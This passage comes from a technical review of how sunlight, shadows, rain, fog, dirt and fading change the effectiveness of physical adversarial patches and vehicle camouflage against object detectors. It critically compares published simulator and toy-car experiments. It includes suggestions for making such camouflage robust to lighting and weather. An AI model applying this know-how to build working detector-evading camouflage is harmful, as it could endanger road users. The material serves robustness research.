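They then left out the relighting, and the attack looked much stronger. Mean average precision, which averages the detector's score over sign types, fell by a further 17 percentage points for the YOLOF detector and 15 for Faster R-CNN. This is probably because an uncorrected patch has full brightness and contrast, so it stands out in a dull photograph more than any printed patch could.

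Changing the geometry mattered much less than relighting. The two comparisons aren't quite equivalent, since the simplest geometric version still moved and scaled the patch to fit the sign, while the version without relighting made no allowance for light. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of any pipeline that pastes a patch over a placeholder and keeps the patch file's original colours.

Attack success also differed widely between real street photographs and the simpler test common in earlier work, which pastes one clean drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds. A 10-by-10-inch patch succeeded against Faster R-CNN 73% of the time on the drawings and 39% of the time on the photographed signs. The team attributes much of the difference to lighting, although the photographs also vary in sign size, viewing angle and obstructions.

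Random colour changes during optimisation barely affected the patches' strength on the benchmark. Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of signs when the patches were optimised without colour changes and between 15.5% and 16.1% with them, depending on how strong the changes were. Using the correct light in the test image had a much larger effect on the score.

### The height of the sun

Simulators offer better than jitter, since CARLA lets the user place the sun. The question is then which positions to choose. The sun's altitude *h* above the horizon depends on latitude φ, the date and the hour:

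$$\sin h = \sin\varphi\,\sin\delta + \cos\varphi\,\cos\delta\,\cos H$$

The declination δ is the latitude where the sun passes directly overhead on that date. For day *N* of the year it is roughly

$$\delta \approx 23.44^\circ \,\sin\!\left(\frac{360^\circ\,(N-81)}{365}\right)$$

The hour angle *H* grows by 15° for each hour away from solar noon, which can differ from clock noon by more than an hour in summer. At solar noon *H* is zero, and north of the tropics the formula simplifies to *h* = 90° − φ + δ. In London, at 51.5° N, the sun's elevation at solar noon ranges from about 15° in late December to 62° in late June. Three hours before or after solar noon, it is about 5° in December and 46° in June.

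The sun's altitude, *h*, determines which panels it lights most. Direct sunlight is proportional to sin *h* on a level bonnet and to cos *h* on a vertical door facing the sun. The fractions below are relative to a surface directly facing the sun. They exclude skylight and the dimming of a low sun by the longer path through the air. The last column shows which RAUCA training sets (the older "base" set and the later "enhanced" set) include each altitude.

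| Sun altitude | When it occurs at 51.5° N | Level bonnet | Door facing the sun | RAUCA training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | never | 1.00 | 0.00 | both |
| 62° | noon in late June | 0.88 | 0.47 | neither |
| 45° | only from early April to early September | 0.71 | 0.71 | enhanced |
| 30° | only from late February to mid-October | 0.50 | 0.87 | base |
| 15° | noon in late December | 0.26 | 0.97 | neither |
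| 10° | twice a day all year | 0.17 | 0.98 | enhanced |

The base set combined sun altitudes of −90°, −30°, 30° and 90° with four fog densities. The first two altitudes are below the horizon, and Zhou and colleagues later noted that CARLA stays dark there. Half of the 40,960 images were therefore night images, and the 16 weather settings amounted to about 12 distinct ones. The sun reaches 90° only in the tropics, on one or two days a year at any given place, and at that angle it puts no direct light on a vertical door. Only the 30° setting lit the sides of the car as the sun does on an ordinary day.

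For the enhanced set, the team changed the sun altitudes to −90°, 10°, 45° and 90°. This is a clear improvement because only a quarter of the images are now dark, down from half, and two of the altitudes put sunlight on the doors. Another quarter still have the sun overhead. Neither set includes twilight, and CARLA could hardly produce it if a sun just below the horizon already makes the scene dark. In reality, a clear sky still gives a few hundred lux at sunset and about 3 lux when the sun is 6° below the horizon.

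Zhou and colleagues do not list any change in the sun's compass direction. The cars stood at 20 random places for each weather condition in the base set and 16 in the enhanced set, so their angle to the sun may have varied, but only by chance.

Training with varied weather made the camouflage more effective. Averaged over six detectors, AP@0.5 fell from 0.233 for a camouflage optimised in CARLA's default weather to 0.17 with the base set and 0.082 with the enhanced set. (The table gives 0.901 for the YOLOX detector with the base set, but the stated average requires about 0.301.) Only the weather changed between the default and the base set, although sun and fog changed together. The enhanced set also added more varied camera positions and the duller sticker material, so its better sun angles may explain little of the further drop. The test images apparently shared the enhanced set's sun angles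 and material, which would favour the camouflage trained on that set.

The separate test on 16 unseen weathers covered five at noon, five at sunset, five at night and one dust storm. The camouflage averaged 0.084, almost the same as before, against 0.591 for a car with a random pattern and 0.729 for a plain one. This is fairly good evidence that the optimised pattern doesn't depend on the exact sun angles of its training set, at least inside CARLA. Zhou and colleagues average over all 16 weathers, so the pattern could still be less effective at sunset.

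### A shadow edge across a door

The sun's height also determines the length of shadows. At noon in London, an 8-metre lamp post casts a 4-metre shadow in June and a 30-metre shadow in December, so far more of the cars on a street are partly in shade in winter.

Suppose such an edge crosses a door with the pale and dark stripes of the earlier examples, whose albedos are 0.60 and 0.05. The sunlit part receives 80,000 lux, and the shaded part receives 10,000 lux from the sky. Within each part the stripes keep their contrast of 0.85. But the shadow draws a new edge through both stripes, and its contrast depends only on the ratio *k* between the two light levels:

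$$C_{\text{edge}} = \frac{k-1}{k+1} = \frac{8-1}{8+1} \approx 0.78$$

The shadow edge is thus nearly as strong as the strongest edge in the design. Most camouflage has less contrast between neighbouring colours than these stripes do. For example, colours with albedos of 0.20 and 0.40 have a contrast of 0.33, and on a door painted with them the shadow edge would be by far the strongest.

A shadow that falls along a pale stripe can almost erase its boundary with a sunlit dark stripe. The shaded pale stripe has a luminance of about 1,910 cd/m² and the sunlit dark stripe about 1,270 cd/m², so the contrast between them is 0.20. If the shadow falls on the dark stripe instead, the contrast rises to 0.98.

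The camera then has to capture both parts of the door in one exposure. The table gives the stored sRGB values (0 to 255) for two exposure times, one suited to the sunlit part and the other, eight times as long, suited to the shaded part.

| Part of the door | Exposed for the sun | Exposed for the shade |
|---|---|---|
| Pale stripe in the sun | 203 | 255 (overexposed) |
| Dark stripe in the sun | 63 | 170 |
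| Pale stripe in the shade | 77 | 203 |
| Dark stripe in the shade | 18 | 63 |

With the first exposure, the stripes differ by 140 levels in the sun and 59 in the shade. With the second, they differ by 85 levels in the sun and 140 in the shade. In both cases, part of the pattern reaches the detector at roughly half contrast while the rest keeps its full contrast, and scaling the whole image's contrast by a single factor cannot reproduce this. Cameras that combine several exposures reduce the imbalance but do not remove the shadow edge.

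The shaded part is also bluer, because its light comes from the sky. If we treat direct sunlight as blackbody radiation at 5,500 K and skylight as blackbody radiation at 10,000 K, light in the shade has very roughly 30% less red and 60% more blue, relative to green, than direct sunlight. A grey stripe that crosses the shadow's edge looks neutral in the sun and bluish in the shade, and no single white balance setting can make both parts neutral.

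Shadow edges differ in sharpness too. The sun's disc is about half a degree wide, so a shadow's edge blurs by nearly 1 cm for every metre between the object casting it and the surface. The blurred edge is 2 mm wide for a door mirror 20 cm away and 9 cm wide for a branch 10 metres away. On a car moving at 50 km/h, the shadow of a fixed branch shifts by 46 cm along the body between frames at 30 frames per second, so a detector that misses the car in one frame soon has another chance to detect it under a different shadow pattern.

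It is unclear whether these edges weaken or strengthen an adversarial texture. The mirror attack by Wang, Yao and colleagues shows that an outline of light alone can make a sign classifier fail. A cut-out that blocks the sun would cast the same kind of outline in shadow, so sensitivity to shadow edges is plausible. But a tree's shadow, like glare, falls by chance, and detectors have been trained on many photographs of cars in dappled shade.

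An experiment in CARLA could measure the effect directly by keeping the car and camera fixed and moving the sun so that a lamp post's shadow crosses the door in small steps. It would repeat this with the camouflage, a random pattern and plain paint. A short piece of code could also imitate shadow edges during optimisation by drawing a random line across the car, dividing the light on one side by a factor of up to ten, and tinting that side blue.

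### Changing the lamp and changing the pixels

Indoor tests can separate the brightness and colour of light more cleanly than street tests can. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) set up a table with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a spoon, a tennis racket and a picture of a person. They lit it with an adjustable colour lamp, filmed it with a webcam, and compared each real change of light with a digital imitation. One patch, designed against YOLOv3, lay beside the objects and was meant to suppress all detections. Another, designed against YOLOv5, overlapped the single object it was meant to hide.

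For the brightness test, they varied the light from 4 to 61 lux and kept the camera's exposure fixed. These levels are very dim by outdoor standards, but at a fixed exposure the important factor is how close the image comes to overexposure. Darkening the scene hardly affected the YOLOv3 patch, but brightening it eventually turned parts of the image pure white, and beyond that point the detector performed as well as it would with no patch. When the team brightened the images digitally over a matching range, the patch worked equally well at every level.

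The results for the second patch were less straightforward. The table gives YOLOv5's confidence in each object with the patch in place, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Light | Person | Plant | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, normal light | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 6 lux | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 15 lux | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 25 lux | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
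| 61 lux | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

More light helped the attack on the person and the bottle, but took the attack on the racket from complete success to near failure. Schack and colleagues tentatively attribute the gains to a lack of light spots, which would mean less overexposure. They don't explain the racket's opposite result, and they call for more tests. They also don't report the confidence without a patch at each light level, so some of the low values at 61 lux may come from an overexposed object rather than from the patch. The racket's result is still hard to dismiss because the change was so large.

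Coloured light made a bigger difference than its digital imitation suggested. To imitate the light, the team trained a small network to find the hue, brightness, contrast and saturation settings that best made a normally lit image look as if it had been taken under the coloured lamp. In one matched pair, YOLOv3's mean average precision was 0.40 in the real coloured light and 0.14 in the imitation, so the simulated attack looked far stronger than the real one.

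Part of that gap has causes other than the lamp. The digital images contained the original patch file, while the real scene contained a paper print with duller colours and softer edges. The network also had only 23 training images. A fairer comparison would start from a photograph of the print and change only its colours.

The YOLOv5 results don't have this problem because they compare the same print under different lamps. Under yellowish light (a hue of 50°), the patch cut the detector's confidence to zero for the bottle and 0.25 for the person. Under magenta light (305°), the values were 0.53 and 0.62, not far below those without a patch. One explanation is that a magenta lamp gives off little green light, so the camera's green channel records little of the pattern. Schack and colleagues point instead to the detector's training photographs, which contain few red and violet scenes.

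The strongest of these effects won't occur on a street at noon, because daylight is never magenta. They matter more at night, when a red brake light or an orange sodium lamp may be the main light on a wrap.

### A model car in three lights

The most direct physical evidence on vehicle camouflage comes from Lou and colleagues, who optimised R-PGA in a renderer that can change the light on the car. They printed R-PGA and five other camouflages as stickers for a 1:24 Audi Q5 and took about 1,200 photographs per method in strong, normal and low light. They photographed all sides of the car from 20 to 50 cm away, at camera pitches of 30° and 60°. The values are YOLOv3's AP@0.5, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

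| Camouflage | Normal light | Strong light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-PGA | 0.1849 | 0.3034 | 0.3637 | 0.2840 |
| ACTIVE | 0.2425 | 0.3466 | 0.3958 | 0.3283 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.2212 | 0.3611 | 0.4534 | 0.3452 |
| GCAC | 0.2345 | 0.6354 | 0.8151 | 0.5617 |
| GRAC | 0.4502 | 0.6144 | 0.8163 | 0.6270 |
| DTA | 0.8035 | 0.7872 | 0.9074 | 0.8327 |
| None (plain car) | 0.9134 | 0.9091 | 0.9169 | 0.9131 |

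The plain car scored about 0.91 in low, normal and strong light, so the detector worked well in all three. But every camouflage was least effective in low light, and all except DTA, which barely worked at all, were also less effective in strong light than in normal light.

Results for GCAC, a 2025 method that corrects for uneven and conflicting camera views during optimisation, show that testing in only one light can be misleading. In normal light it scored 0.2345 (lower is better), slightly better than ACTIVE and among the best results. Its score rose to 0.6354 in strong light and 0.8151 in low light, where it hid the car only a little better than plain paint did.

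R-PGA had the lowest score in every column, but it also weakened when the light changed, with its score rising from 0.1849 in normal light to 0.3034 in strong light and 0.3637 in low light. These rises of 0.12 and 0.18 were slightly larger than ACTIVE's 0.10 and 0.15. GRAC, another 2025 method, models how light interacts with the car, yet its score rose by 0.37 in low light. Modelling light during optimisation therefore didn't reliably make a camouflage less sensitive to light in this test. Lou and colleagues treat RAUCA-E2E as the best earlier method and report that R-PGA leads it by 0.061 on average. ACTIVE has a lower average than RAUCA-E2E, and R-PGA leads it by 0.044.

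It is unclear why low light weakened every camouflage. Cameras amplify noise in dim light, and many then smooth the image, which would remove a pattern's fine detail but leave the car's outline. In the CARLA images by Phute and colleagues, dusk and night had the opposite effect, and even random noise hid the car. The results may differ because a real camera brightens a dim scene more than the simulated one did, but nobody has tested this. Until someone does, simulated night scores are a poor guide to real ones.

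The three light labels are also hard to interpret, because Lou and colleagues give no lux measurements, don't name the light sources, and don't say whether shadows fell across the car. "Strong light" could have weakened the attacks through overexposure, glare on the stickers or hard shadows. They also didn't photograph an unoptimised sticker pattern, so we don't know how much of each result comes from the optimisation.

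Using a toy car causes further problems with lighting and viewpoint. A lamp 50 cm from the near end of a 20 cm model gives that end twice as much light as the far end, while the sun lights both ends of a real car equally. Scaled up, the photographs correspond to a camera 5 to 12 metres from a real car and between 2 and 10 metres above it, roughly the view from a gantry or a low drone. They therefore show more of the roof and bonnet and less of the doors, which a low sun would light.

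The ranking may not hold even for another toy car. Zhou and colleagues photographed a 1:12 Audi e-tron in sunlight, in shadow and in the dark, taking 576 pictures per camouflage. With YOLOv3, their own camouflage scored 0.298 and ACTIVE scored 0.427. What appears to be the same pair of methods ranked in the opposite order on the 1:24 car, with 0.345 for their camouflage and 0.328 for ACTIVE. Differences of a few hundredths between methods are thus smaller than the differences between set-ups. Zhou and colleagues report only the average over the three lighting conditions, so we can't confirm from their results that low light is the hardest for an attacker.

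All the values in the lighting table are for YOLOv3, the 2018 detector that R-PGA was optimised to fool. In Lou and colleagues' simulated tests, R-PGA cut YOLOv3's AP@0.5 from 0.53 to 0.02. The same camouflage lowered the newer DINO detector only from 0.90 to 0.74, and GLIP, which finds objects from a text description, from 0.94 to 0.67. The physical test included neither newer model, so the effect of lighting on R-PGA's weaker attack against these stronger detectors has not been measured.

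## Rain, wet surfaces and fog

Rain usually brings dim, even light and puts water on the road, on the car and in the air. Simulators mostly draw the water in the air, so a frame labelled "rain" can show a dry wrap on a dry road.

### Asphalt darkens, vinyl hardly does

Water fills the small gaps in asphalt and forms a thin film over it. Light that enters the film scatters off the stone and bitumen and heads back up, but rays that meet the water's surface at more than about 49° from the normal can't escape. They reflect back down, and the asphalt gets another chance to absorb them. Call the share of light that the surface sends back down *r*_i (about 47%, averaged over all directions) and the share of incoming light that the water reflects before it enters *r*_e (about 7% under an overcast sky). The wet albedo is then

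$$\rho_{\text{wet}} = \frac{(1-r_e)(1-r_i)\,\rho}{1 - r_i\,\rho}$$

Asphalt with a dry albedo of 0.12 drops to about 0.06 when wet. Real roads will differ from this estimate because the formula treats asphalt as a flat, matt surface.

A print on bare paper darkens in the same way. The pale stripes in the earlier examples drop from 0.60 to about 0.41 and the dark ones from 0.05 to about 0.025, which raises their contrast slightly, from 0.85 to 0.88. Wet paper stickers on a toy car might therefore show a slightly stronger pattern than dry ones, at least until the paper soaks through.

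Vinyl laminate and clear coat don't absorb water. The ink or pigment already lies under a clear layer that traps light as a water film does, so a flat film of water barely darkens them. The film also lowers the head-on reflection from 4% to about 2.4%, because water has a lower refractive index than plastic. Water changes a matte wrap more, since it smooths over the fine bumps and turns a blurred reflection into a sharp one.

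On waxed paint and many films, water gathers into beads a few millimetres wide. Each bead refracts light from the print beneath it and reflects a small part of the sky. If a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 90° view, each pixel covers about 1 cm of a car 10 metres away, so the camera blends a 3 mm bead with its surroundings. Beads should therefore slightly reduce the pattern's contrast without adding visible spots, although this is a geometric estimate, not a measurement. Drops on the camera lens distort much larger areas, but they distort a plain car just as much.

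### The upside-down car in a puddle

A still puddle reflects the car upside down. The reflection shows the view from a point as far below the road as the camera is above it, so the doors and sills appear from a low angle and the bonnet and roof are hidden. The detector's input therefore contains a second view of part of the camouflage, from an angle that attack designers have little reason to include in training.

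The reflection of a texture in standing water gets stronger with distance. Suppose a camera is 1.5 metres above the road and a point on a car door is 0.8 metres above it. At a distance of 10 metres, light from the door meets the water at 77° from the vertical, and the water reflects 26% of it. At 30 metres, the angle is 86° and the water reflects 62%. The asphalt under the water also reflects some light, which lowers the contrast of the mirrored stripes. If the door and road receive equal light, that contrast is about 0.53 at 10 metres and 0.75 at 30 metres. Falling drops break up the reflection, and a damp road without standing water smears it vertically.

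A pattern beside a car can affect a detector. Du and colleagues digitally placed three adversarial strips on the ground around cars in aerial photographs. The strips cut the detector's objectness score (its confidence that a box contains an object) by 81%, compared with 71% for a patch on the roof. When printed, however, the strips worked less well than the roof patches. A reflection on a wet road is fainter than a printed strip, and nobody has optimised it for that position, so its effect is probably smaller.

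The reflection can also make the detector's box too tall. If the box includes both the car and a full-height mirror image, it overlaps the correct box by exactly 50%, the minimum for a correct detection under AP@0.5. Any further error makes the detection count as a miss, even if the car has no adversarial texture.

### Fog adds light and removes contrast

Fog droplets scatter some of the car's light out of the camera's line of sight and scatter other light into it. The standard formula for the light that arrives is

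$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

*J* is the light that leaves the surface, *A* is the brightness of the fog, *d* is the distance, and β measures how dense the fog is. The transmittance *t* is the share of the car's light that gets through. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which *t* falls to 5%, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility.

If the visibility is 100 metres, the car is 30 metres away, and the fog is as bright as a white surface in the same light, the transmittance *t* is 0.41. The pale stripe then looks like a surface of albedo 0.84 and the dark one like a surface of albedo 0.61, so their contrast falls from 0.85 to 0.15. The contrast would be 0.41 at 10 metres and 0.05 at 60 metres.

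Fog obscures the pattern much as gloss does, and the effect grows with distance. It also fades the car's outline against the street, so a detector may miss the car in dense fog for reasons unrelated to the pattern.

*Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov et al., 2026) uses a version of this formula in CascadeRS, a program that adds rain to street photographs. It replaces the distance in metres with a relative depth between 0 and 1, which a neural network estimates from the photograph. The fog therefore has no fixed visibility, and its density depends on the network. With a different depth network, the fog was visibly thicker and the heaviest rain scored as less similar to real rain on a standard image-similarity measure.

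The ALLUDE system by Phute and colleagues uses Unreal's height fog, which thins with altitude. For heavier fog, they raise its density and opacity and make it thin more slowly with height. They don't give a visibility distance, so their "heavy fog" is hard to match to a weather report.

### How programs draw rain

The simplest method draws streaks over a finished picture. Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*, stretch random dots into streaks and add them to the image:

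$$X' = X + R$$

*X* is the clean image and *R* is the layer of rain. In their work the rain itself is the attack, and they optimise the density, direction and brightness of the streaks to make a model fail. They ignore scene lighting and assume that the streaks are too thin for reflection and refraction to matter. The image between the streaks is unchanged, so surfaces still look dry.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) draw one grey streak for every 600 pixels of image area, then blur the picture slightly and multiply its lightness by 0.7. The blur removes some fine detail, but the darkening barely changes a pattern's relative contrast.

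Phute and colleagues render rain in three dimensions. Unreal releases droplets above the scene and gives each one a streak. For heavier rain, they add more and faster droplets, thicken and darken the fog, and dim the sun slightly. They list no material changes among the rain settings, so the road and the car probably stay dry. Their released files include a weather controller from CARLA that could in principle add CARLA's wetness and puddle settings, but they don't describe using it for rain.

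CascadeRS first blends a blurred reflection into the ground, then draws puddles with rippled reflections, then adds fog, and finally adds ten layers of rain streaks at different depths. It uses a segmentation network to mark the road, pavement and driveways, and puts reflections and puddles only there.

| Method | Water in the air | Light | Road | Vehicle surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | streaks | unchanged | dry | dry |
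| Woo and Lee | streaks and blur | whole image darker | dry | dry |
| Phute and colleagues | droplets and fog | slightly dimmer sun | no wet material listed | no wet material listed |
| Tijink and colleagues | streaks and fog | no separate dimming | reflections and puddles | dry |

None of the four methods is known to put water on the car, where the adversarial texture is.

### What streaks leave out

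Tijink and colleagues had people rank versions of the same scenes by realism. Adding reflections on the wet ground raised the score from 1,073 for rain streaks and fog alone to 1,272, and adding puddles as well raised it to 1,351. Two segmentation models also performed worse when the ground was wet, with reflections causing a larger drop than puddles.

The evidence for object detectors is weaker because the team didn't test the wet-ground effects on them separately. They ran the DINO Teacher detector on several kinds of synthetic rain. Its AP@0.5 was 61.3% on the clean photographs and 39.2% on the heaviest CascadeRS rain. PBR, an older method that draws no reflections or puddles, lowered the score to 25.0% at its heaviest setting. Cityscapes-Rain, which also omits them, lowered it only to 56.9%. The effect of "heavy rain" on a detector can therefore vary widely with the rendering method,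 and dense streaks alone can lower the score more than a wet road with moderate streaks. The detector scored 41.1% on real rainy photographs from a different dataset, close to its score on the heaviest CascadeRS rain, but the streets and cars were also different.

Retraining gave a similar split between segmentation and detection. Adding CascadeRS images to one segmentation model's training data raised its overlap score on real rainy roads from 0.59 to 0.79, and on pavements from 0.25 to 0.49. The detector did not improve consistently. The wet-ground effects clearly matter for finding the road, but their importance for finding cars is uncertain.

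CascadeRS also couldn't show a camouflaged car's reflection properly. It creates reflections by taking the part of the photograph above a single horizontal line, near the horizon, and flipping it downwards. In a photograph from a car-mounted camera, most of another car's door lies below that line, so the program would mirror the trees and buildings but very little of the camouflage.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, built CARLA scenes in which water on the road reflects the sun or street lamps and hides lane markings. The benchmark's 14 kinds of misleading scene, which also include shadows, cracks and traffic, lowered the accuracy of lane-detection models by 5.27% on average. Shadows did the most harm. The same glare would affect an adversarial patch painted on a wet road, but the benchmark contains no such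 patches.

A limited search of research papers found no test of an adversarial texture on or beside a real wet road. Researchers could run such a test by hosing down the road and the car on a dry, overcast day, which would show the effect of wet surfaces without rain streaks, fog or a change of light.

### Optimising and testing in the same weather

Phute and colleagues studied weather in two ways, and the results seem to conflict because the two studies held different things fixed. In the larger study, they optimised a new texture for each situation and tested it in the weather it was optimised for. Ten objects, nine weather conditions, five camera paths, four attack algorithms and three detectors gave 5,400 possible configurations. The team sampled 100 of them so that each option appeared about equally often.

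The researchers discarded the 14 configurations in which the detector missed the unaltered object. In the other 86, they counted an attack as successful if it pushed the detector's average precision below 0.5, which happened in 40 cases (46.5%). Average precision fell by at least 0.10 in 72.1% of the 86 cases.

To see which factors mattered, they fitted a logistic regression, a model that predicts the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. They then removed one factor at a time and measured how much worse the model fitted.

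| Factor | Loss of fit when removed | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Target object | 22% | 0.002 |
| Camera path | 10% | 0.020 |
| Weather | 4% | 0.84 |
| Attack algorithm | 2% | 0.51 |
| Detector | under 1% | 0.75 |

The attacks hid all eight traffic lights, four of the eight cars and none of the ten fire hydrants. The success rate was 78% with a fixed, raised camera and 20% with a camera flying past.

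The p-value of 0.84 for weather means that chance alone would often produce differences this large, but it doesn't show that weather has no effect. Each weather condition had only about ten scored cases. If five attacks out of ten succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 81%, so even a big difference between noon and heavy rain could go unnoticed. Discarding the configurations in which the detector missed the unaltered object also removed some of the hardest weather cases, since the team attributes those misses to the weather and the camera path.

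The study also optimises each texture for the weather it is tested in, whereas a real wrap stays the same when the weather changes. The results therefore support a narrower claim, that an optimiser can often find a working texture for a given kind of simulated weather.

### One texture in nine kinds of weather

Their second study, which puts fixed textures on an Audi e-tron and changes the weather, is closer to real use. Most of its DETR scores appeared earlier to show why controls matter. Random noise and CAMOU both left the car visible to DETR at clear noon but hid it almost completely at dusk and at night.

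Results in rain were similar. The earlier table left out medium rain, where noise scored 0.10 and CAMOU 0.02. CAMOU's small lead in all three strengths of rain could easily be due to the particular noise texture, since only one was tested. But in heavy fog, only the noise hid the car.

Dim light may account for more of the simulated rain result than haze does, because noise had no effect in light or medium fog, where DETR still scored 1.00, but nearly hid the car at dusk. The droplets could also be responsible, or the rain settings could include thicker fog than the medium fog setting. The team would have to test each effect separately to find out.

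Noise failed at clear noon and in light and medium fog, and partly failed in light rain, so only these four conditions can show what an optimised pattern adds. RAUCA scored 0.00 in all four, as did the team's own texture, which they had optimised against DETR at clear noon and left unchanged. FCA had no effect at noon but scored 0.06 in light fog and 0.00 in medium fog, although fog should fade its pattern. Lower contrast evidently doesn't always weaken a camouflage, perhaps because the car's outline fades too.

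The raised camera stood still in all nine weather conditions. Each score summarises 48 frames from one position, which may be why so many scores are exactly 0 or 1. When a camera circled the car at a distance at clear noon, the team's own texture scored 0.95, the same as noise, and RAUCA scored 0.49. The team's claim that its texture works in every weather therefore applies to one view of the car.

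The scoring treats DETR's own detections of the car in stock paint as the correct boxes for each frame, so the stock car's 1.00 at night does not independently confirm that DETR located the car accurately. If DETR drew a poor box around the stock car, a better box around the camouflaged car could count as an error.

### Weather filters during optimisation

An attacker who expects bad weather could add it to the training images. Woo and Lee tried this with patches against YOLOv3 in aerial photographs. They pasted each patch into a photograph and then applied one of seven options to the whole picture: brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change.

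The tests covered a patch on the roof, three strips around the car, and two strips at its sides. The table shows results on test photographs with the same weather filters. A larger reduction in objectness or a lower mean average precision (mAP) means a stronger attack. With no patch, mAP was 34.15%.

| Patch | Trained without weather | Trained with weather | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, cut in objectness | 64.09% | 54.44% | 34.75% |
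| Roof, mAP | 7.07% | 6.38% | 16.48% |
| Three strips, cut in objectness | 78.02% | 71.80% | 10.73% |
| Three strips, mAP | 9.52% | 6.57% | 18.01% |
| Two side strips, cut in objectness | 62.43% | 59.36% | 28.49% |
| Two side strips, mAP | 13.50% | 12.28% | 28.86% |

Woo and Lee conclude from the objectness figures that weather training doesn't help and may do harm. By mAP, however, all three patches did better with weather training. Both patterns also appear on test photographs without weather filters. The two measures can disagree because the objectness measure averages how far the scores fall, while mAP depends on whether real cars still rank above false detections. Some of the mAP differences are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so the results don't show a reliable benefit from weather training.

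Much of the drop in detection comes from the filters, which lowered mAP from 56.22% to 34.15% without any patch. Adding a random roof patch halved the remaining mAP.

Woo and Lee suggest that the varied filters pull the optimisation in inconsistent directions. The darkening filter may have made this worse. It multiplies lightness by a random number between 0 and 1, so about one darkened image in five keeps less than 20% of its lightness and shows little of the patch. Rain and fog are only two of the seven options, and the results don't separate them from snow or autumn leaves. RAUCA did benefit from weather training, but its renderer changed the light on the car to match the weather.

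In 2021, Du and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion as Woo and Lee, also by measuring objectness. On their street photographs, a roof patch trained without weather cut objectness by 71%, compared with 60% for one trained with it. In a car park, the results were much closer, with reductions of 88% and 86% respectively.

Neither paper tests the idea in real rain. Du and colleagues printed only patches trained without weather effects and filmed them in sun or shade. The best roof patch lowered the car's average objectness score to about a fifth of its normal value, and the worst lowered it to three quarters. Woo and Lee's paper reports these same measurements as its physical results.

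## Dirt, fading and wear

Rain stops and a wrap dries, but road dirt stays until someone washes the car, and sun damage is permanent. A renderer could represent most of this ageing with four changes to the material:

- Dust and mud put a layer of another colour over the albedo.
- Weathering makes the surface rougher and less glossy.
- Inks fade at different rates, so the red, green and blue albedos drift by different amounts.
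- Scratches and peeling remove parts of the texture and expose the paint underneath.

The attack renderers described earlier leave out fading and wear.

### Dust over the two stripes

Suppose opaque grains of albedo ρ_d cover a fraction *c* of the surface. The grains are too small for the camera to resolve, so it blends them with the texture between them:

$$\rho' = (1 - c)\,\rho + c\,\rho_d$$

With dust of albedo 0.30 over half the surface, the dark stripe rises from 0.05 to 0.175 and the pale one drops from 0.60 to 0.45. Their contrast falls from 0.85 to

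$$C = \frac{0.45 - 0.175}{0.45 + 0.175} = 0.44$$

A reflection equivalent to an albedo of 0.30 would cause the same loss, but only from some camera positions, whereas dust weakens the pattern from every viewing angle and in any light.

The colour of the dirt matters as much as the amount. The second column below is for dust with an albedo of 0.30. The third is for dark grime with an albedo of 0.05, which matches the dark stripe, so the grime changes only the pale stripe.

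| Share of surface covered | Contrast under pale dust | Contrast under dark grime |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| 75% | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Real dirt is also uneven. Wheel spray tends to coat the sills and tail more than the roof, and the edge of a mud splash adds a line to the pattern much as a shadow does.

The simplest way to add dust to a simulated camouflage is to mix the dust color into the texture file before loading the file. The mixing has to use albedos, because the stored sRGB values aren't proportional to reflected light. Averaging the stored values would give a contrast of 0.50, which understates how much contrast the dust removes.

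Dust also covers the clear layer, so editing only the texture leaves that layer's reflection at full strength. On the shaded bonnet in the earlier example, reflected sky had already cut the contrast to 0.29. Dust covering half the surface would lower it to about 0.22, but a renderer that changed only the albedo would give 0.15. A dust model therefore needs to reduce the specular reflection as well as change the albedo.

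### How fast colour and gloss change

The ISO standard *Imaging materials* (2011) describes how to test the colour stability of outdoor prints, including laminated vinyl, but sets no limit on acceptable change. Most laboratories speed up the test with strong lamps, so ISO's *Imaging materials* (2018) compared the accelerated test with exposure at nine outdoor sites.

Decoral's *TR QDP 42 2020* (2020) reports that a powder-coated sample left outdoors in Florida for five years changed colour by a ΔE of 4.14, or about 0.8 a year, and kept 72% of its gloss. Another sample, in Decoral's *TR QDP 14 2020* (2020), changed colour by only 2.26, or about 0.45 a year, but kept just 55% of its gloss. Colour and gloss can change at different rates, so a renderer would need to set them separately. These are a manufacturer's own tests of a decorative coating, not of car paint or a wrap, and the reports don't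 specify which ΔE formula they use.

A color change of about 4 would have little effect on a bold pattern. If that figure were a ΔE00 and the change came entirely from the dark stripe getting lighter, the stripe's albedo would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 and the contrast would fall from 0.85 to 0.79. Pale dust on a tenth of the surface reduces contrast slightly more, and it can build up in days.

Loss of gloss may matter more. As a wrap weathers, it could go through a slightly matte stage, which can hide more of the pattern in direct sun than full gloss does.

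Printed vinyl can change more than these coatings. Milinković, Stančić and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Aging Process on UV Inkjet Black Printed PVC Foil*, put samples under a xenon lamp that imitates daylight. After 216 hours, the bare film had changed by a ΔE00 of 0.4, but a print with three layers of ink and two of varnish had changed by 13.08. If the dark stripe changed by 13.08 entirely through lightening, its albedo would reach 0.13 and the contrast would be 0.65.

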